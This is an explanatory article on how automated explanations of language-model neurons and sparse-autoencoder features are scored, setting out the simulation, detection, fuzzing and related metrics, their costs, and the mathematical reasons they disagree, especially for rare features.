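# Why simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention scores disagree about automated feature explanations

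## Features, explanations and the scores that grade them

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside other language models. One model writes a short explanation of some internal quantity, such as "responds to the names of rivers", and automated tests grade that explanation. Researchers use the grades to decide which explanations to trust and to compare the tools that find the internal quantities. Several tests are in common use, and they often disagree, so an explanation with an excellent grade on one may do badly on another. Much of this disagreement comes from how the tests work.

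### Tokens, neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and produces one of these numbers per token. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect text on which its activation is high and look for what the passages have in common. This works well for a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and they usually explain it by saying that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons,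 so concepts have to share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the standard version as two equations. If $\phi(x)$ is the layer's list of activations at token $x$, then

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

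The encoder, on the left, turns the activations into $m$ numbers, the features, with ReLU replacing any negative value with zero. The decoder, on the right, approximates the original activations by adding up fixed directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Training adjusts $W$, the $b$ terms and the directions to make this approximation accurate while limiting how many features are above zero at once.

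The set of $m$ features is called the dictionary. Zhang and Wang evaluate dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, of which only a few dozen are typically non-zero at any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing because it is so selective.

The two equations also show that the encoder determines when a feature activates, while the direction $d_i$ determines what the feature adds to the model's later computation. An explanation can be about either, and one that describes the first well may not describe the second well. For grading purposes, a neuron and an SAE feature are each a single number that is high on some inputs and low or zero on others, so "feature" can cover both.

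Nobody can read through all of these features by hand. Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, has dictionaries of about 131,000 features for each of its 42 layers, or some 5.5 million features in total. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need more than two centuries.

### From activations to an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern that later work follows. They had GPT-4 write and grade an explanation for every one of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features. It is easiest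 to follow with an example, so suppose there is a feature that is high on the word "key" in its musical sense. (The feature is invented, as are its numbers below.)

Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record where and how strongly each feature activates. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, but this was not enough for every feature. In the large Gemma dictionaries, on average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

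The next step is to choose which passages to show the explanation generator, the model that writes the explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran the model under study on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 on which the neuron's activation was highest. Paulo and colleagues showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each and preferred to sample them from the feature's whole range of activation strengths. Explanations based only on the strongest passages tend to be clear but too narrow (perhaps "keys of classical pieces" for the invented feature), while those based on the whole range can be vague.

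The generator receives each passage with the active tokens between delimiters and their strengths listed afterwards, and an instruction to summarise the pattern concisely. Paulo and colleagues used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B and put the cost at $200 per million features. For one feature, the generator might write "the word 'key' in discussions of music".

The scorer, usually another language model, then uses this explanation to make predictions about test passages, and the researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations. The generator should not have seen the test passages. However, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the current code of delphi, the open-source library that grew out of this work, drew the generator's and the scorer's passages with the same random seed. As a result, the generator had already seen 10 of the 50 test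 passages for every feature.

### Simulation

In simulation, the score that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage and predicts the feature's value at every token. For the invented feature and the passage "She sang it in the key of D", it might go like this:

| | She | sang | it | in | the | key | of | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
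| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is zero throughout another passage, "He lost the key to the car", and the scorer correctly predicts this because nothing in the passage is about music.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers. Chen writes out the form in OpenAI's released code, which pools the tokens of all the passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

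Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and the bars are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means no linear relation. Over the fifteen tokens of the two passages, $r$ is 0.87. It is below 1 because of the smaller activations on "of" and "D", which the explanation gave no reason to expect. The scorer's prediction of 10 where the truth was 8 does not in itself lower the score, since multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlation unchanged.

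The correlation depends a good deal on which passages are included. Most features are zero on most text, so a handful of random passages may contain no activation, which leaves the correlation undefined. The common remedy is top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with randomly drawn ones. Paulo and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce noise in the score that takes little compute but introduces some bias, because the strongest passages are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

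### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a blog post, *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features*, with two cheaper tests. Both treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the feature activates from text on which it does not. Paulo and colleagues, several of whom wrote the post, later gave the full argument. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so predicting whether it is active captures most of its variation, and how strongly it activates matters less. That seems right for very sparse features, but less obviously right for a neuron that is somewhat active on a large share of all text.

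In detection the scorer judges whole passages. It sees five at a time, in shuffled order, and returns a one for each passage that it thinks activates the feature and a zero for each of the others. The invented feature might come up with this batch:

| Passage | Does the feature activate? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| She sang it in the key of D | yes | yes |
| The choir went up a key for the last verse | yes | yes |
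| He lost the key to the car | no | no |
| Rain fell on the coast all morning | no | no |
| The piano in the hall needs tuning | no | yes |

The scorer interprets "discussions of music" too broadly and wrongly accepts the piano example, so it gets four of the five right. It doesn't have to identify which token activated the feature, so detection is more forgiving than simulation, and the missed activations on "of" and "D" don't lower the score here.

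Fuzzing returns to individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. Correct marks fall on tokens where the feature is active, but pipelines differ on how active a token must be. According to Chen's reconstruction, the pipeline behind the stored scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and explanations, marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum. In the first passage, that rule marks "key" (8) and "D" (4) but not "of" (2), which gives "She sang it in the *key* of *D*". A wrongly marked version could be "She *sang* it *in* the key of D".

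Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. A strict scorer would therefore reject the correctly marked passage, since "D" is not the word "key", even though it judged the same passage correctly in detection. An explanation can also do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right kind of token but describes the surrounding context vaguely, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

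### Embedding, surprisal and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues describe three more scores and report two of them as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with related texts getting similar lists. The explanation serves as a search query, and each passage's rating is its similarity to that query. The score is the AUC of these ratings.

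Surprisal scoring rates each passage by how much more probability a language model assigns to it when given the explanation than when given the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The score is again the AUC, because a good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages.

Intervention scoring tests an explanation against the feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers change the feature's value while the model generates text, then measure how much reading that text raises the probability a scorer assigns to the explanation.

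### What the scores cost

Cost was a large part of the reason researchers developed the newer tests. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring explanations on 100 passages per feature, at the prices of the time. Simulation appears twice in their estimates because the scorer can write out its predictions one token after another, or researchers can read all of them at once from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its prompt.

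| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing. It also needs probabilities that the providers of the leading closed models did not expose, so a researcher without a local model had to use the token-by-token form, at roughly thirty times the cost. Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 features. The dollar figures are out of date, but the ratios should hold up better because they depend mostly on token counts.

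The expense also affects which passages researchers test. When each passage is expensive, a study can include only a few per feature and has to make sure that the feature is active in some of them, which is how top-and-random sampling became standard. With a cheap test, Paulo and colleagues could use 200 passages per feature: 100 in which the feature was inactive, and ten from each decile of the activating passages, ranked by activation strength. So a simulation score and a detection score for the same explanation will often come from quite different samples of text, as well as from different tests.

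### One name, several measures

A further complication is that the names do not pin down the measures. Take a detection test with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, the numbers in EleutherAI's original set-up, and suppose that the scorer accepts 45 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 10 of the 20. There are at least four reasonable ways to turn this into a single figure:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.79.
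- Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted (0.9) and the share of non-activating passages rejected (0.5), is 0.70.
- F1 is 0.86. It is the harmonic mean of recall, again 0.9, and precision, the share of accepted passages that really do activate the feature (45 of 55).
- The harmonic mean of the acceptance and rejection rates is 0.64.

The same explanation and scorer can get different scores depending on the metric. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues reported accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy in their case because they used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the two rates, with only four passages of each kind per feature, so a single changed answer changes a feature's score a lot. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026)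 reports one AUC for detection and another for fuzzing. AUC equals balanced accuracy if the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, but the two can differ if it gives degrees of confidence.

The test passages vary at least as much. Van der Ben and colleagues test detection on a feature's strongest passages against random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws up to 50 activating passages from all four quarters of the range of activation strengths, and adds a harder version whose non-activating passages activate a similar feature. The choice of passages changes what the score measures. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that checking whether an explanation matches the strongest inputs measures only recall. This check doesn't test the explanation on weaker activations, or on text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature.

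Passage length also differs. Chen found windows of 17 tokens in Neuronpedia's stored runs for GPT-2 and 127 in its newer runs for Gemma, compared with 32 in delphi and 21 in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for dictionaries. The placement of wrong marks in fuzzing has changed as well. In 2024, EleutherAI marked the wrong tokens in passages that activated the feature, whereas the pipelines Chen examined marked tokens in passages where the feature was inactive. For the invented feature, an older test item would be "She *sang* it *in* the key of D" and a newer one "*Rain* fell on the *coast* all morning". A scorer could reject the newer item just by noticing that the passage isn't about music, which is close to what detection already measures.

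Studies that reuse an existing pipeline still choose their own settings. *Group-SAE* (2024) follows the procedure of Paulo and colleagues for detection and fuzzing, but it uses 64 features per dictionary and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both generator and scorer, and it shows the generator ten random passages alongside ten activating ones.

Papers sometimes use one method's name for another method's score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a simulation score from a procedure it presents as a variant of fuzzing. The scorer predicts which band of activation strength each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bands. The test is sensible, but its score measures something different from the simulation score of Bills and colleagues, which is a correlation over individual tokens.

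All this makes it risky to compare scores across papers. Van der Ben and colleagues showed this by keeping their score definitions fixed while varying the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the generator and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of dictionary did, for every score and both models they tested. They propose that every paper state its corpus, how it selected passages, how many independent draws it made, which generator it used and some measure of stability. Given the variants above, the formula for the score and the source of the non-activating passages belong on that list too.

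## Mathematical analysis: which errors each activation score penalises

Nearly all the input-based scores are functions of the same two lists of numbers, so it is possible to work out mathematically which mistakes in an explanation will lower a score and which will hardly affect it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for 18 metrics, most of them already used in studies of vision and language models.

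### Two lists and a formula

The activation vector $a$ holds the feature's value on every test input, which can be a passage, a token or, for vision models, an image. The concept vector $c$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for how far the explanation applies to each input. In simulation these numbers are the scorer's predicted activations, rescaled, and in detection they are its yes-or-no answers. They could also come from human raters or a labelled dataset. A score is a formula that turns $a$ and $c$ into a single number.

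Many of the formulas need ones and zeros, so researchers pick a threshold above which the feature counts as active. For an SAE feature the obvious threshold is zero. Every input then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Explanation applies | Explanation does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Feature inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

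With these letters for the number of inputs in each group, the measures from the earlier detection example are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right),$$

and the Pearson correlation, when both lists contain only ones and zeros, becomes

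$$r = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than treating the explanation as a predictor of the feature.

The invented feature is high on "key" in its musical sense. The explanation "the word 'key'" covers every activation, so its recall is perfect, but it is too broad because it also covers car keys. "The word 'key' in concert programmes" is too narrow, with perfect precision and poor recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think most real failures are close to one of these two. An explanation that leaves out the necessary context is too broad, and one that names a single meaning of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow.

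### A feature in one passage out of a thousand

How much each mistake lowers a score depends on how common the feature is. Suppose the feature is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the scorer accepts exactly the passages that fit the explanation. A broad explanation fits those 10 passages and 10 others, while a narrow one fits 5 of the 10 and no others.

In general, let $p$ be the share of passages in which the feature is active. For the broad explanation the four shares are $TP=p$, $FP=p$, $FN=0$ and $TN=1-2p$, which gives

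$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1-2p}{1-p}\right) = 1-\frac{p}{2(1-p)}, \qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}}.$$

For the narrow one they are $TP=FN=p/2$, $FP=0$ and $TN=1-p$. Balanced accuracy is then $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{2}+1)=0.75$ whatever $p$ is, and $r=\sqrt{(1-p)/(2-p)}$. In both cases $p$ cancels out of F1, leaving 2/3. Here are the results for the rare feature and for one that is active in 20% of passages:

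| | Broad, 0.1% | Narrow, 0.1% | Broad, 20% | Narrow, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

For the rare feature, half of the broad explanation's predicted activations are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is still nearly perfect because its 10 false positives are only 0.1% of the 9,990 inactive passages. The narrow explanation scores 0.75, even though all its predicted activations are correct. A broad explanation of this feature would score that low only if it fit half of all passages, about 500 times as many as activate the feature. For a feature active on 20% of passages, a broad explanation scores 0.75 when it fits three times as many passages as activate the feature.

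Precision reverses the order, and F1 produces a tie. Correlation also produces a tie for the rare feature, but puts the narrow explanation slightly ahead for the common one. The F1 tie reflects a convention that doubling the true set is as bad as halving it. The narrow explanation makes fewer errors, with five in 10,000 passages against the other explanation's ten.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this error. A feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly under the method of Bills and colleagues. Gao and colleagues expected such failures to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become rarer and more specific. This is consistent with the algebra. If an explanation fits $k$ times as many passages as it should, balanced accuracy falls by $(k-1)p/(2(1-p))$,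 which shrinks along with $p$, while F1 is $2/(1+k)$ at any frequency. For a feature that activates in one passage out of 10,000 and an explanation ten times too broad, balanced accuracy is still above 0.999, but F1 is 0.18 and correlation is 0.32.

The case for F1 so far assumes a perfect scorer. If the explanation is perfect but the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of inactive passages, the feature that is active in 10 of 10,000 passages gets about 100 false positives and 10 true ones. F1 drops to 0.17 and correlation to 0.30, while balanced accuracy barely moves, at 0.995. So for very rare features, F1 at the natural frequency may largely measure how often the scorer wrongly accepts inactive passages. Balanced accuracy is robust to these errors for the same reason that it fails to penalise over-broad explanations.

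### Deleting labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues designed a sanity check for each of the two mistakes. Both start from a neuron and its correct concept vector, which has a one for each input where the concept is present. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the ones to zeros, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random ones until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, then recorded the percentage of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001.

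They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, six with vision models and two with GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. The simulated neurons were active on 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs. A metric passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every column:

| | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
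|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Intersection over union, $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages, which makes it fragile. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model, a change with no functional importance, cosine similarity's performance at picking out correct explanations fell from 0.90 to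 0.04.

On the simulated neurons, balanced accuracy fell every time, as the formula requires. It scored 60% because at the two lowest frequencies it fell by 0.0005 or less, which was too little to meet the threshold. With a lower threshold, it would have passed at those frequencies but failed at even lower ones. F1 falls by a third however rare the concept is, so its threshold needs no such adjustment.

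The real neurons show the same dependence on frequency. In the bird data, where every concept was present in at least 5% of images, balanced accuracy passed the extra-labels test for all the neurons. It passed for about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons, each of which predicts one of the 500 most common tokens.

Random extra labels are a crude stand-in for an explanation that is too broad, because real over-broad explanations add related inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, replacing each class with the next larger category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. F1 and correlation gave essentially the same results as before, but balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, up from 0%, even though they call the results essentially identical. A likely reason is that an ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so doubling it lowers balanced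 accuracy by just 0.0005, whereas a real category can contain many classes. The bias remains, but a broad enough category lowers balanced accuracy noticeably.

None of the real neurons were SAE features. The argument still applies to SAE features because the algebra holds for any number that is high on some inputs and low on others. Most SAE features activate rarely, which is when the failures occur.

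### Picking the right explanation from a list

A metric could respond correctly to both mistakes and still be poor at finding the right explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second kind of test. They took neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet class or a GPT-2 token, and scored every neuron against every candidate concept. A good metric should give correct pairs higher scores than incorrect ones. They measured this with AUPRC, where 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one. The table gives the average over ten settings and three of the individual results.

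| | Average | ImageNet, classes only | ImageNet, classes and broader categories | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Correlation performs best overall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that it beats F1 because turning activations into ones and zeros loses information, and because no single threshold suits all neurons.

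The differences between the columns are more informative than the averages. When the wrong candidates are other classes, even recall is nearly perfect. When the candidates include broader categories, so that "animal" competes with "dog", recall falls sharply and balanced accuracy loses a quarter. On GPT-2, where the candidates are again unrelated to one another, balanced accuracy does slightly better than F1. A flawed metric can therefore work well when none of the wrong candidates is almost right, but automated explanations often are almost right.

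### What sampling does to a good formula

Correlation passes both sanity checks on a uniform sample but fails the extra-labels test with top-and-random sampling, even though the formula is the same. In the worked example, the broad and narrow explanations of the rare feature tie at 0.71 on a uniform sample. If half the passages are instead drawn from those that activate the feature and half at random from all text, passages that wrongly fit the broad explanation make up about 0.05% of the sample, while activating passages make up 50%. The broad explanation's correlation then rises to 0.999 and the narrow one's falls to 0.58, so the broad explanation appears decisively better.

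This calculation leaves out a further weakness of real top-and-random tests. They take the activating half from the strongest passages only, so an explanation can miss all the weaker activations and lose very little score. The missing-labels test does not fully capture this weakness because it deletes labels at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's neuron explanations and found that even the top-scoring ones had a precision of only 0.64, which fits this analysis.

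F1 is no safer, because it accounts for a feature's rarity only if the sample reflects how often the feature is active or a later correction does. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, chose F1 over accuracy because features are inactive far more often than they are active. But they computed it on 50 activating and 50 randomly drawn non-activating passages per feature. With that mixture, the broad explanation of the rare feature gets an expected 0.05 false positives, and its F1 is about 0.9995 instead of 0.67.

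The detection test of Paulo and colleagues, with 100 passages of each kind, has the same limitation. About nine times out of ten, none of the 100 non-activating passages would fit the broad explanation, and it would get full marks. EleutherAI acknowledged the problem in the 2024 post, calling random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. It is possible to say how weak. If a scorer correctly rejects 100 random passages out of 100, the true rate of wrong acceptances could, at the usual 95% confidence, still be as high as 3%. Precision follows from this rate $F$, the recall $R$ and the frequency $p$:

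$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}.$$

With $p=0.001$ and perfect recall, a clean sheet of 100 rejections is compatible with any precision from about 3% to 100%.

The simplest remedy is to test far more random passages. Ten thousand would include about ten that wrongly fit the broad explanation, but testing that many would cost roughly $59,000 per 100,000 features at the prices Paulo and colleagues gave for detection with Llama. Gao and colleagues found precision so expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer that they used short token patterns as explanations instead, which a program can check without a language model.

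A cheaper remedy is to oversample informative inputs and then reduce each one's weight in proportion to how much it was oversampled. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this kind of correction would let a researcher favour activating passages without failing the extra-labels test. In *Rethinking crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations*, Oikarinen applied the method to human ratings of neurons in vision models, though it isn't specific to images. Together with a better way of combining noisy ratings, the method cut the cost of measuring correlation from $45,000 to $800 at the same accuracy.

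### What each score takes a good explanation to be

The choice of formula and sample is only part of the disagreement, because the scores also ask the scorer to predict different things.

Simulation scoring rewards explanations that let a reader predict the feature's strength at each token. The correlation it uses gives strong activations most of the weight. In the two passages about "key" discussed earlier, the explanation that located only the strongest of the three active tokens scored 0.87. An explanation that located all three but could not tell strong from weak would score 0.86, even though it would correctly classify every token as active or inactive, while the first would have a recall of one third.

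Detection scores an explanation as a classifier of passages. If the feature activates somewhere in every passage about music and nowhere else, "passages about music" gets a perfect score, although it doesn't identify "key" as the word that activates the feature.

In fuzzing, the scorer uses the explanation to classify tokens that are already marked, and never has to find the active ones. This penalises over-broad explanations less than one might expect, because a strict scorer accepts a passage only if every marked token fits. Suppose a feature activates on three particular nouns per passage, the explanation is just "nouns", and a fifth of all tokens are nouns. Three randomly marked tokens will all be nouns in about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the wrongly marked passages, so the explanation gets a balanced accuracy of 0.996. With one marked token per passage, it would get 0.9.

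Widely used scores share these properties. Neuronpedia uses balanced accuracy for fuzzing, over 100 activating passages and 100 others with randomly highlighted tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the automated score in SAEBench as average precision, but the formula it gives is plain accuracy, the share of passages that the scorer judges correctly. At natural frequencies, plain accuracy is worse than balanced accuracy, because an explanation that fits nothing would have an accuracy of 0.999 for the rare feature.

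### Is a yes-or-no classifier enough?

The case that Paulo and colleagues make for yes-or-no tests, that they capture most of a sparse feature's variance, can be checked. The predictor they have in mind gives the average non-zero activation when the feature should be active and zero otherwise. Let the feature be active on a share $p$ of tokens, and let its activations there have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The total variance is $p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\sigma^2$. A perfect yes-or-no predictor accounts for the first term, so the share of variance that it captures is

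$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Sparsity enters only through the factor $1-p$, which is already close to 1 for any sparse feature. The spread of the non-zero activations matters much more. If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, a perfect classifier captures 80% of the variance of a rare feature. If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, as in an exponential distribution, it captures 50%, and its correlation with the true activations is 0.71, the same as for the explanation that was twice as broad as it should be. Making that feature rarer, from 20% of tokens to 0.1%, raises the share only from 44% to 50%. The argument is therefore sound against features that are active on most tokens, but for sparse features it depends on how widely the non-zero activations vary, which sparsity does not determine.

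Variance may also be the wrong measure, because small differences in activation strength could matter to the model. Quirke and colleagues tested this directly in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. Using two small language models, they trained dictionaries whose features could only be 0 or 1, and put the reconstructed activations back into the model. This worsened next-word prediction more than ordinary dictionaries of the same sparsity did. Some of the loss may come from the difficulty of training binary features, but the result suggests that the model uses information in the activation strengths. In one of the ordinary dictionaries, they also found a feature whose strongest 70% of activations were in the documentation inside Python code, while the weaker ones were in all sorts of text. Labelling this feature only as active or inactive describes it poorly, because being active means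 different things at different strengths.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the general objection that a full account of a feature must also explain its strength or show that the strength doesn't matter. Its examples come from neurons and similar units in specially trained models, not from SAEs. One unit involved in counting brackets has three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The values of some other units grow steadily through the passage, which helps the model pay more attention to recent tokens. Both kinds are easy to describe in words, but "inside a list" would get full marks on detection for the bracket unit, and mentioning depth would not change the score.

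A yes-or-no test seems a reasonable first filter for SAE features, since an explanation that cannot predict when a feature is active is unlikely to predict how strongly it activates. But the test cannot show that activation strength is unimportant. The sparsity of SAE features makes the test attractive, but it also allows broad explanations to score well on balanced accuracy.

### What no function of the two lists can measure

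The analysis above covers only how the input determines the feature's value. Oikarinen and colleagues define a separate function from the feature's value to the model's output, with the rest of the layer held fixed. They consider this second function equally important, and say that leaving it out may be the most significant limitation of their framework.

If two features are active on exactly the same tokens to the same degree, they have the same activation vector, so any explanation gets the same score for both. A better metric or larger sample could not separate them. In an example from Bills and colleagues, a neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would perfectly describe when either neuron activates, but it would not show which of the two it is.

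Bills and colleagues proposed one score that involves the output. In ablation scoring, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, researchers replace the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's predictions change. They compare this with the change from replacing the true activations with the neuron's average. An error in the simulated activations therefore counts in proportion to its effect on the output. But the explanation still only has to predict activations, so "full stops" would do equally well for both neurons on this score too.

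## Measurements across features: frequency, density and the choice of counterexamples

The frequency $p$ in the formulas above is a share of passages, because detection judges whole passages. Dictionaries usually come with each feature's activation density, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is non-zero. The two figures can differ greatly, and the difference determines how many counterexamples are available for a test.

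### From tokens to passages

Suppose that a feature has density $d$ and that each token activates it independently of the others. A passage of $n$ tokens then contains no activation with probability $(1-d)^n$, so the feature's frequency is

$$p = 1-(1-d)^n .$$

Here is the result for 17 tokens (Neuronpedia's older runs), 32 (the passages of Paulo and colleagues) and 128 (those of *Beyond Token Scale*):

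| Density | 17 tokens | 32 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 72.4% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 96.6% | 99.9999% |

Most SAE features have densities at or below that of the top row. In the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, fewer than 60 features are non-zero at a typical token, so the average density in a dictionary of 131,000 is below 0.05%. Features this sparse are inactive in nearly all passages, whereas a feature with a density of 10% is inactive in only 3% of 32-token passages and in almost no 128-token ones.

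A large corpus makes it easier to find counterexamples for dense features, but only up to a point. Ten million tokens make 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. About 10,700 of these would not activate a feature with 10% density, compared with 250 for a feature with 20% density and three for one with 30%. A detection test could still find 100 counterexamples for the first feature, but they would be unusual passages. If the feature responds to nouns, for instance, they would be passages such as columns of figures and strings of punctuation, and the score would depend on how the scorer handles those.

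Real activations are not independent. The invented "key" feature was active on three tokens of one passage and none of the next, and text about music tends to come in long stretches. It is possible to allow for this exactly. The average number of active tokens per passage is $nd$. It is also $pm$, where $m$ is the average number of active tokens in those passages that have any. Therefore

$$p = \frac{nd}{m}.$$

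With independent tokens and a density of 10%, $m$ is 3.3. If the activations cluster so that an active passage has 16 active tokens on average, the frequency falls from 97% to 20%, so four passages in five can serve as counterexamples. Activations cluster more for a feature that responds to a topic than for one that responds to a part of speech, which is spread over almost all text.

### What dense features respond to

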